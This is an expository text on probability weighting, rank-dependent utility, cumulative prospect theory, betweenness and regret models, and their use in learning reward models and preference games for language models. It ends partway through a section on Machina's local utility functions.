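Under expected utility, an outcome with a 20% chance has a weight of 0.2 in a lottery's value. Kahneman and Tversky explained the Allais choices by dropping this assumption. In their 1979 theory, a probability weighting function w converts each stated probability into its weight in a person's choices. Small probabilities get weights above their stated values and large ones get weights below them, while certainty keeps a weight of one. Later theorists kept the weighting function but applied it differently, because weighting each probability separately has a serious fault.

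### The fault in weighting each probability separately

Suppose a lottery's value is Σ w(pᵢ)u(xᵢ), where w is the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. This function gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.132. One lottery offers a 10% chance of 100, and a second offers a 5% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 99. Both pay nothing otherwise. The second lottery is stochastically dominated, since it has the same chance of winning and sometimes pays less. But its two 5% chances have a combined weight of 0.263, so its value is about 40% higher than that of the first.

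The error grows with the number of outcomes. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) describes a lottery with a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes, all between 1 and 1.001, and a 1% chance of nothing. With the 1992 estimates, weighting each probability separately makes this lottery equivalent to receiving 6.9 for certain, more than six times its highest prize. A reward model with this fault would favour a treatment simply because someone had divided its benefits into many slightly different outcomes.

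Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem and assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before valuing the rest. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) reports that most economists find this fix unsatisfactory and rarely use it.

### Weights that depend on rank

The economist John Quiggin published a better repair in 1982. List the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ. Apply w to the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, and subtract the same quantity for the outcome above it:

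πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

V = Σ πᵢu(xᵢ).

This is rank-dependent utility (RDU). The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so the weights πᵢ are never negative and add up to one. If w(p) = p, each weight equals the probability of its outcome and the model reduces to expected utility.

In the example with prizes of 100 and 99, the 100 gets a weight of w(0.05) = 0.132 and the 99 gets w(0.10) − w(0.05) = 0.055. These add up to the weight of a single 10% chance, so replacing half of a 10% chance of 100 with an equal chance of 99 lowers the value slightly, as it should.

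To see why this works for every lottery, write the same value as

V = u(xₙ) + Σ w(p₁ + … + pᵢ)[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)],

with the sum running from i = 1 to n − 1. The person is certain to do at least as well as the worst outcome, and each bracket is the gain in utility from one outcome to the next better one. No bracket is negative, and w never falls as its argument rises. If one lottery gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level as another, it therefore has at least as high a value. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, cite a proof by Quiggin that, under mild assumptions, no other model of probability weighting avoids violations of dominance.

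Both theories fix this by making an outcome's weight depend on the lottery's other outcomes. For example, in a lottery with a 40% chance of 30, a 30% chance of 24 and a 30% chance of 18, lowering the 30 to 23 makes 24 the best prize. The 1992 weighting function gives these weights.

| Prize | Chance | Weight when the first prize is 30 | Weight when the first prize is 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 23 | 40% | 0.370 | 0.215 |
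| 24 | 30% | 0.164 | 0.318 |
| 18 | 30% | 0.466 | 0.466 |

The weight on 24 nearly doubles, although neither the prize nor its chance has changed. The worst prize also has a 30% chance, but its weight is much larger than the weight on 24 in both lotteries. In general, this weighting function gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes when they are unlikely and takes weight from those in the middle.

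### Gains, losses and the common-ratio choices

Tversky and Kahneman combined ranked weights with a distinction between gains and losses in 1992, and called the result cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Outcomes are changes from a reference point, often what the person has now. Their value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each extra unit of gain or loss matter slightly less than the one before. The factor 2.25, usually written λ, makes losses count for more than equal gains, which is loss aversion. The weighting function is

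w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At γ = 1 it returns the stated probability. At 0.61 it gives too much weight to chances below about one in three and too little to chances above that. The weights for gains start from the best outcome, as in RDU. For losses they start from the worst outcome, with w applied to the chance of doing at least as badly. The lottery's value is the weighted sum of both parts.

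Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed another popular form, w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a), with a and b positive. It equals p when both parameters are 1, and with b = 1 and a below 1 it is shaped much like Tversky and Kahneman's function. It rises with p for every positive a and b, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's function decreases over part of its range if γ is below about 0.28. A program that fits γ therefore needs a lower limit on it to keep the protection against dominated choices.

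We can apply these formulas to the common-ratio choices, measuring value in units of v(3,000), so that v(4,000) = (4/3)^0.88 = 1.288. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.78, and the sure 3,000 is worth 1. Dividing both chances by four makes the 20% chance of 4,000 worth 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.34 and the 25% chance of 3,000 worth 0.29. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the sure 3,000 in the first question and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants did.

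The preference switches between the two questions only because the weighting function distorts the probabilities. With undistorted probabilities, the 80% gamble would be worth 1.03 and the person would take it. In both questions the gamble's chance of winning is four-fifths of the safer option's, but w(0.8) is 61% of w(1), while w(0.2) is 90% of w(0.25). The gamble's larger prize is enough to offset a 10% reduction in weight but not a 39% reduction. The same calculation, with the weighting function for losses, also reproduces both majority choices between losses.

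CPT also does better than expected utility when each is combined with logit noise. If the noise is set so that 80% of people take the sure 3,000, CPT predicts that 57% will choose the 20% chance of 4,000, while expected utility predicts 41%. Kahneman and Tversky found that 65% did.

Loss aversion addresses Rabin's puzzle about small bets. For a coin flip that wins 110 or loses 100, the weighted gain is worth about 26 and the weighted loss about 59, so a person with these parameters refuses. They would need a possible gain of about 274 to risk losing 100. Refusing the small bet doesn't commit them to refusing every large one, because the value function has the same shape at any scale. They would accept a coin flip that risked 1,000 for a gain of 2,800.

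### Fitting the model to choices

To use CPT in a reward model, an engineer replaces money with a learned score s(x) for each outcome, which might come from a table with one number per outcome or from a neural network. The exponent of 0.88 is then unnecessary, because freely learned scores can reproduce that curvature. For each lottery, the program subtracts the score of the reference point, r, from every outcome's score and multiplies any negative result by λ. It sorts the outcomes, adds up their probabilities from each end, applies w and takes differences to get the weights. The weighted sum, V, replaces expected utility in the logit rule. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores, γ, λ, r and β to reduce the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices.

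For a lottery with only gains, a small rise in one outcome's score raises V by that rise times the outcome's weight. In the lottery with prizes of 30, 24 and 18, an expected-utility learner would divide its correction among the three scores in the proportions 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while a CPT learner would use 0.370, 0.164 and 0.466. An error in the weighting function therefore leads to errors in the system's estimates of what people value.

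The order of monetary outcomes is known in advance, but the order of medical outcomes or pieces of text depends on their scores, which change during training. When two scores cross, their outcomes exchange ranks. V stays continuous, because tied outcomes share the same total weight in either order, but its gradient jumps. If the order, the weighting function and β are fixed, and all outcomes are gains, V is linear in the scores and the loss is convex, as it is for the standard learner. If the order can change, V has a different formula for each order, and gradient descent can settle on the wrong order. An engineer could avoid much of this difficulty by first learning the order from people's choices between sure outcomes and then holding it fixed.

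The reference point is harder to determine. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary under expected utility, but under CPT, adding a constant to every score can turn losses into gains. Take Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. With a reference point of 1,000, the gamble is worth 0.77 times the sure gain of 500, so CPT predicts that the person will take the sure 1,500. With a reference point of 2,000, the gamble is 0.84 times as bad as the sure loss of 500, so CPT predicts that the person will gamble. Both predictions match the majority choices, but the experimenters had set the reference point. When we train a reward model, we don't know whether a patient judges a treatment against their health today, their health last year or the recovery they were hoping for. Patients may also use different reference points, and a single fitted r would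 then describe few of them.

Different combinations of parameters can also fit the same choices equally well. A lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has value w(p)u(x). Raising both factors to the same positive power leaves the order of all such lotteries unchanged, so even perfectly consistent answers to questions about them cannot separate the curvature of the utilities from the shape of the weighting function. Bernheim and Sprenger estimated an exponent of 0.941 and a γ of 0.715 from lotteries of this kind. Wakker points out that linear utility fits exactly as well if the weighting function is raised to the power 1/0.941. When answers are noisy, the two versions can predict different choice frequencies, but a learner that uses this difference is relying on its noise model to infer people's values. Lotteries with two different prizes above zero can distinguish the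 two versions.

Loss aversion is also hard to separate from probability weighting. In a coin flip between a gain and a loss, the loss is multiplied by λ and by its own probability weight. With the 1992 estimates, λ = 2.25 and the weights at 50% are 0.454 for the loss and 0.421 for the gain, so the loss counts 2.43 times as much. A learner that sees only coin flips can estimate the 2.43 but not how much of it comes from λ. According to *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, a common behavioural definition of loss aversion can conflate it with differences in probability weighting under CPT. The engineer also has to fix the scale of the scores by convention, as in the standard learner.

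### A direct test of rank dependence

Economists had mostly estimated CPT from lotteries with two outcomes, which say little about rank unless the analyst also assumes a particular formula for utility. Bernheim and Sprenger designed a test that needs no such formula. It uses lotteries with three prizes, X, Y and Z. They raised Y by a small amount m and asked how far they could cut Z before the participant no longer preferred the changed lottery. If the cut is k, then

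w_Y[u(Y + m) − u(Y)] = w_Z[u(Z) − u(Z − k)].

X is the same in both lotteries, so it appears on neither side. Under expected utility or separate weighting, its size shouldn't affect k. Under CPT, k should change suddenly when X passes Y, because Y then changes rank and gets a new weight. For small changes, the percentage change in k equals the percentage change in the ratio of the weights.

Bernheim and Sprenger tested 153 participants, with Y set at $24, Z at $18, m at $5 and X at values from $19 to $34. When X has a 40% chance and Y and Z have 30% each, the 1992 estimates predict a cut of $1.67 if X is the best prize and $3.22 if it is in the middle. The participants' average was about $4.30 in both cases. Across three sets of probabilities, they found that the weights changed by no more than 3%, and they could rule out changes larger than 7%. CPT fitted to the same people's answers about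 simple gambles predicted changes of 22 to 46%.

CPT predicts that rank makes no difference if w is nearly a straight line, but w did not appear to be straight in these tasks. When Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed, the answers implied, under CPT, that the average slope of w was about 19% lower between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. The absence of a rank effect implied a constant slope over the same range, so CPT cannot explain both results.

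Separate weighting fitted these answers better, but it failed another of Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments. They split a prize with probability p into two slightly different prizes, each with probability p/2. Separate weighting predicts that the split will make the lottery much more attractive, and CPT predicts almost no change, but participants valued the split lottery less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with more outcomes because they are harder to understand, and that the special appeal of certainty is one example of this dislike.

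### The defence of CPT and the follow-up experiments

Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that the experiment measured participants' shortcuts instead of their preferences. Each participant answered 980 questions, mostly about nearly identical lotteries, which typically weighed a 30% chance of a few extra dollars against a possible loss of a few dollars. The shared prize X was always in the left-hand column, which made it easy to ignore. Anyone who ignored X would show no rank dependence, whatever their preferences. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Weber and Kirsner, who used similar lotteries but asked people to price each one separately, and found rank dependence.

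Ignoring X is a plausible shortcut that fits the answers well. The participants' responses to changes in probability don't rule it out, since someone who ignores X can still compare the chances of Y and Z. Bernheim and Sprenger had therefore run a second experiment in which the two lotteries shared no prize, and again found no rank dependence of the kind CPT predicts. Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that these lotteries were even harder to judge and the stakes just as small. They also object that the main experiment moved Y only between the middle and best ranks, where they say rank dependence is weak. But CPT fitted to the participants' own gambles predicted a large change there.

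Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, answered several of these criticisms with an online experiment on about 700 people in seven conditions. They showed the lotteries as pictures, let participants practise drawing from them, and shortened the task to nine decisions in six conditions. They also included cases in which X was the worst prize. The table shows the average cuts in the condition closest to the original experiment, alongside predictions calculated from the 1992 estimates.

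| X (40% chance) | Rank of X | Cut predicted by CPT | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | Best | $1.67 | $4.35 |
| $22 | Middle | $3.22 | $4.27 |
| $3 | Worst | $9.40 | $4.25 |

In further questions in each condition, X differed by $1 between the two lotteries, so participants could not ignore it as identical in both. They noticed the difference, since their answers changed with which lottery had the larger X, but the average cut again hardly depended on rank.

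Wakker is right that, in general, failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. But the standard errors of the average cuts in the table are below 30 cents, and CPT with its usual parameters predicts differences of several dollars. His objection about incentives is stronger. The difference between the lotteries gives people more reason to think carefully than the size of the prizes does, and most conditions with larger prizes kept m at $5. Only one condition with real payments raised m, to $20, and only one participant in 20 was paid.

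Wakker sees possible rank dependence in that condition. Adjusted to the original scale, the cut was $4.07 when X was the best prize, $3.52 when it was in the middle and $3.42 when it was the worst. CPT with the usual weighting function predicts that the cut should rise in that order, but it fell. If the pattern is real, it is closer to a 1996 result by Birnbaum and McIntosh. Wakker describes that result as a more serious violation of CPT, because the weight on a prize fell when the prize moved from the middle to an extreme rank. The drop from $4.07 to $3.52 is only about twice its standard error, so it could easily be chance in a study with seven conditions.

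The defenders' best experimental support comes from other methods. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg (2007) used larger differences and unknown probabilities, and their main results supported rank dependence. But Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, acknowledges that two of their six tests of another prediction found violations of CPT. He also accepts that a correct analysis of how Bernheim and Sprenger's subjects responded to changing probabilities would probably show violations, though of a kind researchers already knew about. So the two sides disagree more about whether a better theory is available than about whether CPT is exactly right.

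Bernheim and Sprenger's alternative, which combines separate weighting with a dislike of many outcomes, has weak support. Wakker counted three papers in which people mostly preferred fewer outcomes, nine in which they mostly preferred more, and five with no clear direction. The dislike would also have to be very strong to bring the value of the 99-prize lottery down from 6.9 to a sensible level.

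For a reward learner, the dispute matters most when lotteries have three or more outcomes. For two-outcome lotteries without losses, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 formula and CPT give identical values, because the original theory did not weight the lower prize. Wakker lists several studies, including Gonzalez and Wu's *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory* (2022), that suggest weighting each outcome separately may fit students' choices as well as CPT does when lotteries have up to about four outcomes. An engineer whose system will face options with dozens of outcomes still has a good reason to use ranked weights, because they rule out dominated choices even if people don't weight outcomes that way.

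## Which other models give up the independence axiom?

Expected utility's indifference lines are straight and parallel. Rank-dependent utility and CPT drop both properties, although the Allais choices only require the lines to fan out. Some theorists have therefore kept the lines straight and let their slopes vary, while others let the lines curve in new ways. Other models score pairs of lotteries instead of giving each lottery its own value, so they have no fixed set of lines.

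If a learner assumes that a person's indifference curves are straight, it rules out the possibility that the person prefers a coin flip between two options to both of the options. Curved ones can allow this preference.

### Straight lines with different slopes

Indifference lines are straight under an axiom called betweenness. If a person prefers p to q, every mixture of the two must lie between them in preference, and if p and q are equally good, every mixture must be just as good. Betweenness does not restrict what happens when p and q are each mixed with a third lottery, so the lines need not be parallel. Their slope, which measures risk aversion, can change from one line to the next but not along a line. Prelec similarly writes that betweenness amounts to assuming that violations of independence come from a systematic link between a person's local risk aversion and how good the gamble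 is.

The economist Chew Soo Hong developed weighted utility, an early model of this kind, which Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, sets out in detail. Each outcome has a utility u and a positive weight g, and a lottery's value is

V(p) = Σ pᵢg(xᵢ)u(xᵢ) / Σ pᵢg(xᵢ).

An outcome with weight 2 counts as if it were twice as likely, relative to an outcome with weight 1. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave expected utility. Setting V equal to a constant c and multiplying out gives Σ pᵢg(xᵢ)(u(xᵢ) − c) = 0, which is linear in the probabilities, so each indifference curve is a straight line.

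Suppose utility is proportional to money, winning nothing has a weight of 2, and 3,000 and 4,000 each have a weight of 1. The indifference lines have a slope of 3 at the corner where winning nothing is certain, 6 through the sure 3,000, and 7 at the top corner. The options in each of Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio questions lie on a line of slope 4, so this person chooses the sure 3,000 in the first question and the riskier of the two long shots in the second.

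Fishburn also gives three indifferences that seem reasonable but that weighted utility cannot fit:

- nothing for sure, and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000
- a 50% chance of winning $2,000, and an 80% chance of winning $2,000 with a 20% chance of losing $1,000
- a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and a 70% chance of losing $1,000 with a 30% chance of winning $2,000.

Given the first indifference, the second requires the weights on the gain and the loss to add up to 3 times the weight on getting nothing, but the third requires them to add up to only 1⅓ times that weight.

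### Disappointment aversion

In the model that Faruk Gul published in 1991, an outcome's weight depends on how it compares with the lottery as a whole. Outcomes worse than the lottery's value are disappointing and count 1 + δ times, where δ measures the person's aversion to disappointment. The value V is the solution of

Σ pᵢgᵢ(u(xᵢ) − V) = 0, with gᵢ = 1 + δ if u(xᵢ) < V and gᵢ = 1 otherwise.

The weights also depend on V, because V determines which outcomes disappoint. A program can still find V easily, because the sum falls steadily as V rises and so crosses zero exactly once. Replacing any outcome with a better one raises the sum, so V must rise to return the sum to zero. The model therefore never gives a dominated lottery a higher value than the lottery that dominates it.

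To apply this to Kahneman and Tversky's Allais pair, let utility equal money and set δ = 1. If only winning nothing disappoints, the gamble with the 1% chance of nothing has the value

V = (0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400) / (0.99 + 2 × 0.01) = 2,409/1.01 = 2,385.

Both prizes are above 2,385, so only winning nothing does disappoint. The same method gives the other values.

| Option | Value with δ = 0 (expected utility) | Value with δ = 1 |
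|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for sure | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400 | 2,409 | 2,385 |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 816 | 492 |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 825 | 494 |

The expected-utility maximiser takes the riskier option both times. The disappointment-averse person takes the sure 2,400 and then the 33% chance of 2,500, as most participants did. The sure amount carries no risk of disappointment, so the gamble's 1% chance of paying nothing is enough to make this person reject it. In the other question, both options will probably pay nothing, and the risk of disappointment is nearly the same. With utility equal to money, any δ between about 0.4 and 4 produces this pattern.

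Below the indifference line through the sure middle prize, Gul's model with δ = 1 gives the same indifference lines as the weighted-utility example. Above that line, the middle prize also counts as a disappointment. With prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, the slope of the indifference lines rises from 3 to 6 as lotteries improve up to the sure 3,000, then falls back to 3 at the top corner. The lines therefore fan out below the sure 3,000 and fan in above it, although the model has only one more parameter than expected utility.

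### Curved lines

Quadratic utility gives a value h to every pair of outcomes, with h(x, y) = h(y, x), and averages it over two independent draws from the same lottery:

V(p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼh(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If h(x, y) is the average of u(x) and u(y), this reduces to expected utility. It does not reduce to expected utility for someone who multiplies a lottery's expected utility by its total chance of winning anything. Let 4,000 have a utility of 1 and 3,000 a utility of 0.64. The sure 3,000 is worth 1 × 0.64 = 0.64, and an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A coin flip between them gives a 90% chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.72, so it is worth 0.648, and this person prefers it to either one alone. Other choices of h describe people who dislike mixtures.

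Quadratic utility is easy to fit because V is linear in the entries of h. The learner can therefore run the standard logistic regression with the products pᵢpⱼ as inputs, and the loss remains convex. But with ten outcomes, the learner has to estimate 55 entries of h instead of ten utilities.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva proposed cautious expected utility in 2015. In this model, a person has a set U of utility functions, perhaps because they are unsure how much the money will matter to them. They find the lottery's certainty equivalent (the sure amount that is exactly as good) under each function and use the lowest:

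V(p) = min over u in U of u⁻¹(Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)).

A sure amount is its own certainty equivalent under every function, so caution never lowers its value.

For example, take someone who may have to repay a debt of 3,000. Without the debt, their utility is proportional to money. With it, amounts well short of 3,000 are almost useless, so 1,500 has a utility of 0.1, 3,000 has 0.9 and 4,000 has 1, with straight lines between these points. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 without the debt and about 2,810 with it. The person values each gamble at the lower of its two figures, so they prefer a sure 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000 are both worth less without the debt, at 800 and 750, so here the person switches to the riskier option.

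A lottery is at least as good as a sure amount x only if it is at least as good as x under every function in the set. For each function, the lotteries exactly as good as x lie on a straight line in the triangle. The lotteries on the better side of all these lines form a region that contains every mixture of its members, so a cautious person never dislikes mixing two equally good lotteries and sometimes likes it. However, the person gains nothing by mixing a gamble with an equally good sure amount, because every such mixture has the same certainty equivalent as the gamble under the function that sets the gamble's value.

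### Do people obey betweenness?

In *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, Camerer and Ho (1994) found widespread violations of betweenness and ruled out intransitive preferences as their source. The violations were less systematic when people saw a mixture in stages, as a chance of playing one gamble or the other, instead of as a single list of final probabilities. So people do not treat the two descriptions as the same lottery, although all the models above assume they do. Camerer and Ho also fitted Gul's model and two forms of probability weighting to data from nine studies. Each added one parameter to expected utility and fitted much better. Gul's model can therefore improve on expected utility even though it assumes betweenness, which people violate.

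According to McGranaghan and colleagues, early experiments found violations in opposite directions, with some finding that people like mixtures and others that people avoid them. Their 2026 experiment measured this directly with 2,102 online participants. In one task, a participant might state the prize H that makes a 90% chance of H exactly as good as $27 for sure. In another, the alternative to the sure $27 is a mixture that gives a 90% chance of receiving $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble. Under betweenness, the same H makes the person indifferent in both tasks. Someone who likes mixtures will accept a smaller H in the mixture task.

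Across 20 combinations of probabilities, participants generally liked the mixtures. They liked them more as the gamble's chance of winning or its share of the mixture fell. The preference was weak near the probabilities used by Allais and by Kahneman and Tversky, which helps explain why betweenness models fit the classic choices.

The design also connects the two classic effects. Let H₁ be the prize stated in the plain gamble task, H₂ the prize stated in the mixture task, and H₃ the prize stated when both options are long shots. The common-ratio preference is H₁ − H₃, and the common-consequence preference is H₂ − H₃. The difference between them, H₁ − H₂, is the liking for mixtures. Betweenness implies that this difference is zero, so the two preferences must be equally strong. Betweenness therefore cannot explain why, in much of the range, only the common-consequence effect was reversed.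 Cautious expected utility cannot explain this pattern either, because these mixtures combine a gamble with a sure amount.

But people varied widely. The most common individual pattern, which combined this reversal with a common-ratio preference and a liking for mixtures, accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the stated prizes reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise. They propose a form of quadratic utility, which they call upside potential, in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings. They designed it after seeing these results, so it needs a test on new data.

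Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, suggest that people switch to a different utility function when a disappointing outcome becomes likely. Such a person could prefer $50 for sure to an even chance of $100 or $20, because a 50% chance of $20 is worrying. The same person could prefer a mixture of the two, with a 20% chance of $100, a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $20, to the sure $50. This pattern violates betweenness, but Honda and Sun offer it only as a numerical example.

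Their experiment tested a different prediction. In each of ten rows, participants chose between a two-outcome lottery and a three-outcome lottery. Both lotteries in a row had the same worst outcome with the same probability. This outcome rose from 0 towards 400 points down the table, while the other prizes and all the probabilities stayed fixed. Under expected utility, the worst outcome adds the same amount to both options, so it cancels and nobody should switch between them as it rises. The same is true under rank-dependent utility and CPT, because the outcome's rank never changes. Gul's model with standard risk-averse parameters also predicts no switching. But 120 of the 217 participants (55%) switched.

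This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two options had equal expected value in every row, so many people may have had little reason to prefer either. Participants marked a single row at which to switch, and an indifferent person could have put the mark anywhere. Those who switched also split almost evenly, 63 in one direction and 57 in the other. But 84% of them switched again in a second table, where only the chance of the worst outcome varied, compared with 41% of the others. Honda and Sun then used each person's two switching points to predict where Allais-type reversals would occur. In common-ratio questions, 35% of participants reversed where the model predicted that they could, and 4% where it predicted that they would not, a gap that random marks would not easily produce.

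### Choosing differently on purpose

Someone who likes mixtures can create one by changing their answer when a question is repeated. If an experimenter asks the same question three times and pays out one answer chosen at random, choosing A twice and B once gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Economists call this deliberate randomisation. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva studied it in 2017, and several later experiments used similar designs. The experimenters repeat a question either at scattered points in the session or openly several times in a row. People who change their answer when the repetitions are in a row probably haven't forgotten their previous one. McGranaghan and colleagues conclude from this work that people often prefer to create mixtures.

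A logit learner would count these changes as noise. Suppose the person who multiplies expected utility by the chance of winning has a utility of 0.66 for 3,000, instead of 0.64. Asked once, they take the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000. If they are asked many times and one answer is picked at random for payment, they do best by taking the sure amount six times in seven. The learner would treat their choices of the gamble as mistakes, although more time or attention would not remove them. It would also infer that 3,000 has a utility above 0.8, because an expected utility maximizer would prefer the sure amount only if its utility were that high.

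Some of the inconsistency in repeated choices may therefore reflect preference, but repeating a question cannot show how much. People may also vary their answers because they are nearly indifferent. Repetition also cannot distinguish people who dislike mixtures from people who are neutral about them, since both can give the same answer every time. A more direct test would offer the coin flip as a third option at a small price, because someone who pays for it is not merely making random errors between two options they find equally good.

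### Models that score pairs of lotteries

The models so far give every lottery a value, so preferences cannot go in a circle. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility drops this requirement. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, measuring the preference for x over y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For lotteries,

φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the person prefers p to q when this is positive. "Skew-symmetric" refers to the change of sign when x and y swap places, and "bilinear" means that the formula is linear in p and linear in q. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), it is expected utility. Weighted utility is another special case, with φ(x, y) = g(x)g(y)[u(x) − u(y)].

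Regret theory, which David Bell and the team of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published separately in 1982, gives φ a psychological meaning. A person compares what they receive with what the other option would have given them, and large differences cause disproportionate regret. For instance, let φ(x, y) be the square of the difference in thousands, with a minus sign if x is smaller. For the sure 3,000 against an 80% chance of 4,000,

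φ = 0.2 × 3² − 0.8 × 1² = 1,

so the person takes the sure amount. For the 25% chance of 3,000 against the 20% chance of 4,000, drawn independently, the result is −0.65, so they take the riskier long shot and show the Allais pattern.

The same φ produces a cycle. This person prefers a 30% chance of 10,000 to a sure 3,500, the sure 3,500 to an 80% chance of 5,000, and the 80% chance of 5,000 to the 30% chance of 10,000. No reward model that gives each option one score can reproduce these preferences. If mixtures are allowed, there is still a best choice, by a theorem that Fishburn credits to Kreweras (1961). A lottery that gives the 30% gamble with probability of about 10%, the sure amount with about 30% and the 80% gamble with about 61% is at least as good as each of the three options.

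### Preference games for language models

Some recent methods for training language models have the same mathematical form. In Nash learning from human feedback, engineers estimate the probability P(y, y′) that a rater prefers response y to response y′. They then look for a policy, a probability distribution over responses, that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the payoff of policy π₁ against policy π₂ as

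π₁ᵀPπ₂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ π₁(yᵢ)π₂(yⱼ)P(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Several training algorithms use this payoff, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Since P(y, y′) + P(y′, y) = 1, subtracting ½ from every entry of P gives a skew-symmetric φ. One policy beats another exactly when φ is positive, so the preference game is SSB utility applied to policies.

Like regret theory, these preference games allow cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability ⅔. Under the logit rule, each win requires a reward difference of log 2. The three differences would then add up to 3 log 2, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no rewards fit all three win rates. A preference game can represent all three, and an equal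 mixture of the responses then wins half the time against each. Pooling raters who disagree can create such a cycle even if each rater's preferences are consistent.

The games still assume that win probability is linear in the mixture. This is true by definition if a rater compares one random response from each policy, but it is a strong assumption if the aim is to predict which policy people would choose when comparing whole policies. For example, nearly everyone prefers $3,001 to $3,000, so P is close to 1 for this pair. A lottery with a 51% chance of $3,001 and nothing otherwise therefore wins about 51% of comparisons with a sure $3,000. It counts as the better option, though hardly anyone would choose it.

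Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, describe a different failure of linearity, using self-driving cars as an example. Suppose 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one. Linearity implies that an even mixture of the two policies will win 45% of comparisons with the comfortable policy. But a majority prefers the mixture to either policy, perhaps because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. They report a similar trend in a study with real users. They propose asking about each criterion separately, assuming linearity only within a criterion, and combining the results with a non-linear rule. In their study, people preferred the resulting policies overall to those from the ordinary game.

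Horwitz and colleagues relax linearity differently. They replace the average over the opponent's responses with a measure that gives more weight to bad results. This makes the payoff non-linear in the opponent's mixture but leaves it linear in the policy's own mixture, so it could not represent the preferences of the people who preferred the mixed driving policy to both of its parts.

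## What is a local utility function, and how could a reward model use it?

Each model that gives up the independence axiom commits the learner to a formula, and experimenters have found choices that contradict most of these formulas. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, suggested a way to manage without one. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and smooth preferences are nearly linear over small changes, just as a small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. So a person with smooth preferences ranks small changes to a given lottery almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Machina called the utility function that gives this ranking the local utility function. It can differ from one starting lottery to the next.

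### The derivative of a preference

Let V be the preference functional, which gives each whole lottery a value. Let F be the starting lottery, with probability fᵢ of outcome xᵢ, and let G be a lottery close to F, with probabilities gᵢ. If V is smooth,

V(G) ≈ V(F) + Σ (gᵢ − fᵢ) U(xᵢ; F),

and the error shrinks faster than the distance between F and G. U(x; F) is the derivative of V with respect to the probability of x, taken at F. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on G is Σ gᵢU(xᵢ; F), which is the expected utility of G for someone with the utility function U(x; F).

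Allais claimed in 1988 that a local utility function cannot be well defined for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and Machina (1995) replied in *2 Errors in the Allais Impossibility Theorem*. The definition is complicated by the fact that probabilities must add up to one, so none can change alone. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, therefore defines the derivative only for sets of probability changes that add up to zero. Adding a constant to every U(x; F) then has no effect, as with ordinary utilities.

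The easiest way to find U(x; F) is to mix F with a small probability t of getting x, and measure how fast V changes as t rises from zero. Statisticians use the same calculation to find how strongly an estimate responds to a small amount of data at one value, and they call the result an influence function. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2024) shows that the influence function equals the local utility function once the additive constant is fixed.

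For example, suppose someone values a lottery at its mean minus 0.01 times its variance. Mixing in a small chance of x changes the mean μ at the rate x − μ, and the variance at the rate (x − μ)² minus the current variance. Leaving out the terms that do not involve x gives

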